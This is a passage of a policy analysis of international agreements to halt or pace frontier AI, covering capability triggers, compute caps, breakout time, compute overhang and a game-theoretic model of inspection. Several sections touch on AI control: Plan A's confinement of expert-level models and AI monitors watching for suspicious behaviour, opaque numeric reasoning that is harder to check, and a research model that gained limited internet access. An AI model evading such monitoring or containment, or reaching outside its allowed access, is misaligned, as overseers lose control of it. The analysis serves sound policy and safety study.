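A member that later left would be in a similar position. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They left these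 out of the draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

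## The case for halting only when a dangerous capability appears

A capability-triggered halt is politically attractive mainly because a government that would never give up today's AI models might still promise to stop once there is evidence that a new one is dangerous. Companies would have to pay for audits and security, but if no dangerous capability appeared, nobody would lose a useful model. Under MIRI's cap, people would go without better general-purpose models from the first day, whether or not the danger turned out to be real.

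A trigger also targets the harm directly, while a cap uses computing power as a stand-in for it. A cap forbids a large model that is harmless but allows a small one that is good at designing pathogens. A reliable test for the dangerous ability would distinguish the two.

People who disagree about the future might also be able to sign the same conditional agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues this in a 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research. Some of the dispute over slowing AI down comes from different predictions about how far such automation can go. Someone who thinks it will stall can sign without expecting a halt, while someone who expects it soon gets a commitment to halt if it happens. IFP also fears that without a prepared plan, a frightened public would push politicians into cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

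A government that agreed to a capability-triggered halt because it expected that no model would ever meet the trigger will have a strong reason to dispute the test when one does.

Supporters can reply that a test result would at least be persuasive. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) observe that the public and politicians may respond only to concrete harm. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who wants testers to work backwards from the evidence that would convince a policymaker. Righetti's example is a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A clear positive result would make a much stronger case for stopping than a count of arithmetic operations.

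### Treaties, red lines and if-then commitments

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that combines a compute threshold with audits. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it over time. They would test models above it at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings as well as their answers. They might also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are below a set level. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure its development paused.

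The institutes therefore use the compute threshold to select models for audit, and the audit results determine which of those models must stop. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian projects, and the authors think it could not work without the United States and China. The treaty would track chip sales but not limit how many chips a state could own.

The proposal is unclear about whether the pause applies when test results are inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows only if they determine that it does. Testers will often be unable to reach either conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, and small changes to the wording of a question can change the results significantly. If inconclusive results triggered the pause, few models above the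 threshold could go ahead, and the treaty would work much like a compute cap. Allowing development to continue in such cases would let a dangerous model through when the test was weak.

Most of the testers would also come from the country they might have to stop. Deep access to a model may require a security clearance, so Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to recognise one another's results. The United States would then have to accept a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe enough, and vice versa.

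International red lines are a simpler idea, in which governments agree on a short list of things that AI must never do or be able to do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach such an agreement by the end of 2026. A framework convention that Scholefield and colleagues review would draw the line at "unacceptable risk" and forbid development beyond it until adequate safety and control methods existed. Such a list is easy to explain, but someone still has to devise a test for each item.

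If-then commitments are promises to take specific steps if a model reaches a certain capability. Several AI companies have made them in their safety policies. IFP proposes a version for automated AI research, in response to a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

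Under IFP's version, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers to other work, such as helping more people use existing AI or making further automation safer. IFP says progress might still be much faster than it is today. This is milder than a halt, which may be why it appeals to people who dislike bans. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they would support managing the pace of development.

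### What a state may hold the day before

Suppose an agreement halts development once a model can run an AI research project by itself. The day before any model passes that test, a state could legally have nearly everything it needs to build a model that would pass.

| Lawful the day before the trigger | Work left if the state defies the halt |
|---|---|
| Chips in running data centres, with power and cooling | Assign them to the forbidden training run |
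| The staff who built the latest model | Keep them at work, or call them back |
| The weights of a model just short of the trigger | Train that model further |
| Promising methods that nobody has tried | Run the experiments and use what works |
| Detailed results from the official tests | Work on the tasks that the model still fails |

Only the second column counts towards breakout time. The work might take days if a little more training is enough, but nobody can say how long it would take if it needs a new idea. The state could also be one that never built a leading model but stole someone else's weights. Scholefield and colleagues want security audits partly because of this risk.

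The prospect of a halt also gives states a reason to stockpile chips and hire engineers beforehand, because both would shorten their breakout time afterwards. Even a government that does not plan to cheat has this reason if it suspects that its rivals might.

IFP's own recommendations would add to the stockpile of chips. Besides thresholds, the report calls for enough electricity and data centres to keep the United States ahead, and for tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, to give Washington more time and leverage. These steps are sensible for a country that wants to keep its lead, but it would then reach the threshold with even more computing power. After the threshold, many of those chips would move from research to serving customers, but their owner could move them back.

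A stockpile has some deterrent value, because a country with idle chips can restart quickly if it catches a rival cheating. The leader responds this way in Gan's model. But if both countries restart at full speed, the race that the halt was supposed to prevent resumes at a point closer to the finish.

### How far models improve between tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The best public models have reached up to 27 hours.

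Suppose inspectors test a developer's best model every three months, and governments then take a month to decide. If the developer reaches the trigger just after a test, four months pass before anyone orders a halt. Task length, which doubles every 3.6 months, would grow by a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, in that time. A trigger set at 27 hours would therefore stop development at about 58 hours. If the developer instead reached the trigger midway between tests, the delay would be two and a half months, and task length would grow about 1.6-fold.

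The example leaves out the time needed to run the tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so test runs could in theory finish in a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and staff have to check whether the model cheated. METR also skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

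Negotiators could also easily misjudge the pace. IFP's report cites a doubling time of roughly seven months, at which a four-month delay adds only about 50%. A treaty designed around that older figure would therefore have left far too small a margin.

The tests have also lagged behind the models. In May 2026, when METR published its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR did not add longer tasks until its November update, so for about six months its published tasks were too short for the best models. At the current pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would have more than tripled in that time.

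Longer tasks solve only part of the problem, because some important abilities are hard to score. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is reassuring about how close AI is to replacing researchers. But research depends on the kind of judgement needed to design useful tests, so a trigger for automated research would have to measure it, and scoring it takes human experts, who are slow and may disagree.

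METR's trend is more certain than its measurement of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is more than four months of progress, about as long as the whole delay in the example.

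The choice of measure could matter even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's pace of progress, a 33-fold gap is about a year and a half, so two treaties with the same task-length threshold could halt development that far apart if one measured it with benchmarks and the other with real work.

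### Setting the trigger early

An agreement can allow for these delays by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. The following table estimates how far below, assuming that danger rises with task length, METR's trend continues, and a state that broke the halt could maintain that pace.

| What the margin has to cover | Months of progress | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Three months between tests and one to decide | 4 | 2.2-fold |
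| Possible error in measured task length | 4.3 | 2.3-fold |
| A breakout time of one year after the halt | 12 | 10-fold |
| Total | about 20 | about 50-fold |

A halt at 27 hours would leave this much room only if the danger began at about 1,350 hours, or eight months of full-time work. If AI research sped up further, even that much room would be too little. A state working alone might be slower than the whole industry, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

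A capability trigger set this early loses much of its appeal because it would stop models that are not yet dangerous, based on a guess about where the danger lies. That is also the main complaint about compute caps. The trigger would still have one advantage over a cap, because it measures the model itself. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model without exceeding a compute cap.

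### Acting on forecasts

Another way to gain time is to act on what developers expect their next models to do. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

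In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, judged that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

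A forecast can therefore trigger a threshold before a dangerous model exists. But rivals would find it hard to use the evidence behind this one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the speed-up at about two times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The threshold of two is well inside that range, so a government that wanted to carry on could argue that nobody had crossed it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors, and a foreign government facing a damaging halt would want to see that evidence.

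Independent measurements may not settle the matter either. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested faster progress after its Mythos models, while benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

OpenAI has also acted before a test confirmed the danger. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and described stronger safeguards. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Under such a rule, a developer that could not make its case would have to stop, even if no test had found a dangerous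 capability.

OpenAI has since called for developers to agree on a series of shared thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers could use scaling laws to know before training a model that it would cross a threshold, but MIRI points out that they would not know what the model would be able to do. OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold would be.

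### Preparing the halt in advance

Governments could also shorten the delay by settling in advance which test counts, who reads the result and what order will follow. With monthly tests, two weeks to run each one and a decision within a day, task length would grow by about a third before the order, whereas it more than doubled in the earlier example.

IFP recommends some of the groundwork. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry that would develop ways to check how others use their chips. The consortium would also coordinate the construction of a data centre designed for full verification. IFP also wants American officials to use their existing AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. This work would be useful under a compute cap too, and little would be lost if nobody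 ever ordered a halt.

Stopping the computers is the fastest part of a halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had recently paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI's managers control the machines, can read the logs and have no reason to fake a shutdown. Rival governments would first have to agree that a model had met the trigger. Each would then have to order its own companies to stop and verify that the other side had done the same, knowing that it could fall behind if it stopped alone. The 35 seconds cover only the time between an order and a shutdown inside one company. Governments could argue over the test for months before any of them ordered a halt, and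 they might never order one. Inspectors would have to keep checking for as long as a halt lasted.

A fast switch is also useful only while the person in charge of it wants the jobs to stop. OpenAI could resume training after eleven days because a pause leaves the chips, staff and models in place, and a government could do the same. Stopping the jobs quickly keeps a state from getting closer to the forbidden capability, but does not lengthen its breakout time. To lengthen it, the agreement would have to specify beforehand what happens to the chips and weights after the trigger.

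## Two plans between a compute cap and a capability trigger

Two 2026 proposals differ on how to handle chips and model weights. Plan A would let the global chip stock keep growing, but only in data centres that rival governments can inspect. The LessWrong proposal from September would limit both chips and models to guarantee a minimum breakout time.

### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. In the same scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. The authors recommend this course but do not predict that governments will take it. *Introducing Plan A* explains that they assume America makes good decisions, while other countries still act in their own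 interests and cheat when it benefits them.

In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through customer records and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides audit. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that getting it ready would take one or two years. Some chips would probably stay hidden.

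Companies would also have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. Dozens of companies could then catch up with the leaders, and none would gain much from a discovery that its rivals could copy at once. But a government planning a breakout would also know the best methods.

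Existing companies would keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the most brilliant human experts.

*Introducing Plan A* chooses that level because the methods that more or less make today's models behave as intended might still work there. If they fail, operators could confine the models. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and AI systems from other companies would watch for suspicious behaviour. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would work on making superintelligence safe. In the scenario they succeed around 2040, though *Introducing Plan A* allows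 that it could take until 2100.

Plan A therefore limits capability, as a trigger does, but enforces the limit by controlling chips. It would not leave a long breakout time, because a government that expelled the auditors during the pause would have expert-level AI, the best published methods and far more computing power than anyone has today. The plan relies instead on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres.

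### Why the chips would keep growing

The AI Futures Project thinks computing power is easier to control than algorithms, so it would try to slow algorithmic progress and let models improve mainly through larger training runs. Guards can stop people from taking chips away, but a covert project can use a new training method as soon as someone publishes or steals it.

Spare chips would also let developers choose safer methods that need more computation. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which helps people notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might reach the same ability with less computation, but would be much harder to check. The two governments could ban that design and use more chips to reach the same ability without it. The main objection is that the extra chips would speed up the race if the deal failed.

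*Introducing Plan A* also expects a static deal to fail eventually. It cites the JCPOA and New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous models easier to train, until someone could do it with a university laboratory's equipment. No inspectors could find every computer of that size. The authors want governments to get what they need from the deal before then.

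One of them estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly degrading within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, a 25-year deal would have less than a one-in-five chance of surviving intact. But the risk need not stay constant, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Plan A's moving ceiling adds another risk, because the two governments must agree again each time they raise the ceiling.

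Another author puts the odds of a great future at roughly 95% with ten years of Plan A done well, 50% with ten years of harsh compute caps and no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and they compare a well-run version of one policy with a crude version of the other. The authors care about more than the length of a delay because they think ten years without capable AI to study and use in research could achieve less than five years with it.

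In an online discussion of the plan, one participant preferred the opposite arrangement, with tight limits on chips while algorithms kept improving, and thought the chip limits alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Another thought this idea was competitive with the published plan.

### Plan S

*AI 2040* also includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would halt the development of superintelligence. This is essentially the low compute cap already described, since the AI Futures Project links to MIRI's draft treaty as an example. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last until someone can make superintelligence safe, potentially for decades.

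A co-author of Plan A wrote in the same discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate either plan with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

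This reverses the order of events in *AI 2040*, where the deal with China comes before serious regulation at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had already suggested in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that starting at home might be better. They argue that this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

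### Who decides how high the ceiling goes

Plan A is much more specific about the chips than about how governments would settle disputes over the ceiling. *AI 2040* gives an example from 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

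The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of confrontation with a procedure. It questions whether either government would make its economy so vulnerable to a rival without knowing how they would settle disagreements. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt any better procedure that someone proposed. The author also argued that even an unstructured deal would be a big improvement on the present race. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to sign would still want to know who could stop its companies, and on what evidence.

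The same critique raises a privacy problem. Auditors who can check what a data centre is doing may also be able to read what people ask the AI systems there. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody stored consumers' queries, while up to a hundred billion could run without one. The author who replied said the plan would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of compute had this guarantee.

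Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the terms are the obstacle. Beijing would be attracted by public algorithms and time to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment. Every proposed change to the ceiling could reopen this argument, because it will usually suit one side better.

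### Starting from the breakout time

The LessWrong proposal would replace this bargaining with a rule that breakout time must be at least two to three years. Its author wrote it quickly, hoping to publish well before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi due in late September.

The author argues that a model can be harmless and still too advanced to allow. If each advance in AI speeds up the next, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it. A violator starting from a ceiling just below the danger level might then reach that level before anyone noticed. The author considers an AI dangerous if it can improve itself without human researchers or help someone carry out a biological attack. Breakout time has to be measured to whichever of these capabilities comes first.

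The limit would change with circumstances. Fixed limits can provide less breakout time as circumstances change, as they did in Iran's case. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) warned that returning to the JCPOA's original terms would give much less confidence than before, partly because of Iran's recent nuclear progress.

Under the LessWrong proposal, an international authority could tighten the limits when this happened. Suppose the best permitted model, Model 8, is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authority would consider ordering the destruction of Model 8's weights and lowering the ceiling to Model 7. If someone instead released the weights of a model above the ceiling, nobody could recall every copy, so the authority would cut the number of chips anyone could hold.

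Deleting a model would be harder to enforce than reducing a stock of chips. Weights are a computer file, so inspectors could watch a company erase its copies without knowing whether another existed elsewhere. Businesses that used the model would lose it because of a leak they had nothing to do with. Under Plan A, governments would only delay better models, whereas this proposal could also take away models people already rely on.

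The rule would also have to cover whole countries. The proposal limits the chips held by "any one entity", which could mean a company. A government that seized the chips of ten companies, each at the limit, would have ten times the limit. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, this would cut a three-year breakout to about eleven months.

### What governments would have to measure

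The proposal suggests that GPT-6 is a fair exchange for the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips. Whether the exchange is fair depends on what limits a violator.

Suppose a violator starting from Fable 5.0 would need 36 months with the smaller stock of chips. Doubling the chips would reduce this to about 25 months on Gan's assumption about research, or to 18 months if training runs caused all the delay. Starting from GPT-6 with the smaller stock would have to save about 11 months in the first case, or 18 in the second, to match doubling the chips. Nobody has measured either saving.

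The effect of a leaked method is just as hard to estimate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An authority that tested the method only on small runs might leave the ceiling unchanged, while a violator with a large data centre could train four times as efficiently. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to settle such questions.

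Forecasters can use a mathematical model of AI progress to convert measurements like these into estimates of time. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to test a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI system in their own AI research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous system, which was only slightly worse.

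Governments could estimate breakout time in a similar way, by giving the simulated developer only the chips and models that a violator would have. The result would be only as accurate as its assumptions, even if it were stated to the day. If the estimate were three times too long, a target of two years would leave only eight months. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3, a factor of more than two, and that is only one of the inputs.

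The United States and China would also want different estimates of breakout time. The models that the author would delete (GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1) are all American. With a short estimate, American companies would lose their best products and Chinese companies would be closer to the frontier, while a long estimate would preserve the American lead. Each government would probably favour the experts whose estimate suited it, and American companies would hold much of the evidence.

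The United States and China might not need to agree on a breakout time at first. The JCPOA set limits on centrifuges and kilograms of enriched uranium, and the one-year breakout time was Washington's estimate of what those limits achieved. The two countries could likewise agree on a list of models and a number of chips, while each relied on its own private estimate of breakout time. This would help much less when a new method leaked, because someone would then have to decide how much time had been lost and which models or chips had to be removed.

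### Whether two to three years is still possible

In September the author thought AI was one or two years from full self-improvement at the current pace. If so, an agreement that froze the best models and left today's chips in place might already miss the target. The best models with public weights were six to eight months behind the best private ones, so deleting private models can push the starting point back by at most that much.

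The table shows what this would mean if public models were seven months behind and a violator could otherwise match the current pace. It uses Gan's assumption about chips and research. Each percentage is the share of the violator's present computing power that it could keep.

| Best model available | Breakout time with present chips | Chips allowed for two years | Chips allowed for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
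| Best private model, short estimate | 12 months | 25% | 11% |
| Best private model, long estimate | 24 months | 100% | 44% |
| Best public model, short estimate | 19 months | 63% | 28% |
| Best public model, long estimate | 31 months | 100% | 74% |

On these assumptions the target is still possible, but three years would always require fewer chips. Deleting the private models would let people keep more chips. The benefit might be smaller than the table suggests, because developers who had built a model would know how to build it again. On the other hand, a violator working alone might be slower than today's industry, which shares ideas and keeps adding chips.

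Some estimates are now shorter. In November, Jurkovic (2026) wrote in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that superintelligence might arrive in early 2028 if nobody slowed development, and that AI would probably automate much of AI research in 2027. That would put full self-improvement near or below the short end of the author's range.

Companies could stop the starting point from moving closer to danger while governments negotiated. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from improving their models to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, and want governments to use that year to put Plan A or Plan S in place. A slowdown would also help with a limit based on breakout time, because companies would build fewer advanced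 models that they would later have to delete under an agreement.

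## How much time growing compute takes away

Plan A would hold AI models at a ceiling for years while companies went on building data centres, and so would a capability-triggered halt that set no limit on chips. The computing power that builds up under such a limit is called a compute overhang. If the limit failed, the extra chips would make progress faster than it would have been when the limit began.

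People once used overhangs to argue against slowing down at all. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this older argument. If the smartest AIs always needed most of the world's chips, no single discovery could suddenly put thousands of very fast AIs to work, and people would have time to adapt. The page replies that racing ahead would be suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. People who make the newer version of the argument accept a slowdown and object only to letting the number of chips grow during it.

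### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, made this objection in its July 2026 piece *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The title compares the growing stock of chips to tinder piled up next to a fire that a city has only just stopped at its gates.

Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about fivefold a year in the early 2030s and much more slowly after that. Davidson puts the total at about 100 times the 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. He cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

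Unused methods add to the overhang. Plan A requires companies to publish new methods, and governments then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could apply all the banned methods at once. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, a commenter said that an overlooked algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect if the number of chips had kept growing while algorithms had not improved.

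More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to set off a very fast intelligence explosion. Governments would have more potential violators to watch, and each of them might be tempted to move first for fear that another would.

Davidson grants that the harm depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, leaving a 10% risk of extinction, the chips built under Plan A could create the danger the plan was supposed to avoid.

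The estimate of less than a day is probably too short, because it assumes that every part of the research speeds up with more chips. A researcher, whether human or AI, may need to see the result of one experiment before designing the next. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would take more than five weeks however many chips the project had. That would still leave very little time to discover the project and complete a response.

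### Freezing the chips instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new computing capacity and new chip factories, and let models improve slowly through better software. Without a growing overhang, governments would find it easier to slow down or pause when they needed to.

The main drawback is that without more chips, developers might have to use models that reason in strings of numbers instead of readable words. This concern led the AI Futures Project to prefer more chips. Davidson replies that researchers will have to learn to make such models safe eventually, and could get help from weaker AI that they already trust.

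New methods would probably also leak to covert projects. To limit this, Davidson suggests improving security, favoring methods that work only with very large numbers of chips, and tuning software to hardware that covert projects don't have.

A commenter on Forethought's site thought that advancing AI through software would be meaningfully worse than advancing it through more compute. They argued that someone might discover a new kind of AI that learns from far less data, and nobody could predict when. Governments would also have to argue over which lines of research to allow, whereas inspectors can check compute by counting chips.

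Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would start with software, because changing course later would be easier. Governments that had frozen the number of chips could build more, though this would take a while. Governments that had let the number grow a hundredfold would have to destroy extremely valuable data centres and factories to go back. The argument is convincing about chips but less so about software. Nobody can withdraw a method once people know it, so starting with software also gives up something that governments cannot recover.

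### Gan's model of a pause

Davidson's figures show how fast an explosion might be after the deal had failed. Gan's model shows how the overhang would shorten breakout time while both sides were still complying. It starts from a rule for the pace of AI progress:

pace = φ(F) × (research compute)^0.5

F is the capability of the best AI model, from 0 (AI that can automate machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). φ(F) is research productivity, which rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. The exponent is 0.5 because Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research. Since computing power doubles every six months in the model, the pace of research at a given capability doubles every year.

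The same rule applies to the follower's own research, which uses far less computing power. The follower also closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month by picking up methods from the leader.

Suppose both countries pause, with the follower six months behind. Neither improves its models, so the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. The follower's breakout time is therefore 12 months only if it cheats on the first day. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74. Anyone who judged the agreement by comparing the two countries' best models would miss this decline.

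An inspection standard that works at the start of a pause can therefore stop working later. Suppose inspectors can guarantee that they will discover a violation within ten months. If the violation begins on the first day of the pause, they will discover it at least two months before the follower would overtake the leader. If it begins a year later, the follower would overtake the leader more than a month before the ten months were up.

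### What each side would pay for inspection

Gan combines these breakout times with a simple game in which each government chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. The outcomes have the following values:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 to each |
| Both countries race | 1.0 to each |
| One country advances and the other never responds | 3.2 to the violator, 0.6 to the other |

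Gan calculates these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

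Without inspection, each government does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race and each gets 1.0. Inspection can change this. If inspectors discover a violation in time, the other country restarts its own development and the violator gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a probability p of timely discovery, cheating stops being worthwhile when

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%.

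A 32% chance of discovery costs more to achieve when the breakout time is shorter, because inspectors have less time to find anything. Gan measures inspection by the number of discoveries it would produce per month if someone were cheating, and sets the cost to each country at 27 per unit of this rate. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspection. That limits the rate to 0.056 a month, or one discovery every 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of discovery reaches 32% after 6.89 months. The agreement therefore needs a breakout time of at least 6.89 months, even if the leader can restart immediately.

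| Months into the pause | Follower's breakout time | Discovery rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the breakout time falls to 6.89 months and cooperation stops being worthwhile. By month 24, both governments would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough inspection.

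The date the agreement ends depends heavily on the cost of inspection and the speed of the response. At half the cost, the agreement can last until month 31.8, after which a cheating follower could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends. At twice the cost, the agreement cannot start. A one-month delay in implementation moves the end from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

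Even while the agreement holds, it provides limited security. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. With the most inspection that both countries would pay for, a violator who starts on the first day still has about a 50% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

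Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the agreement's end at month 18.9 is not a forecast. The finding that breakout time falls as chips accumulate depends much less on these choices. Doubling the time a full-speed project takes to get from F = 0 to F = 1 moves the end of the agreement only to month 19.1. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would end at month 10.9.

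### How risk changes the bargain

Gan also runs the game with the catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project scenario that much of the model is based on. With those figures, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of inspection can prevent cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough that the leader would carry out the threat. Cooperation can then last only until month 10.4, when breakout time becomes too short to sustain it.

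A lower risk doesn't solve the problem. If unrestrained development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the leader would be willing to restart from the first day, but both governments would gain so little from avoiding a race that they would stop paying for inspection almost immediately.

The countries can make the agreement last longer by also promising to do equal amounts of safety research and checking that both keep the promise. In Gan's example, this makes a mutual pause safer and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, as long as checking the research does not cost too much. The breakout time still shrinks at the same rate, but each country has more to lose by cheating.

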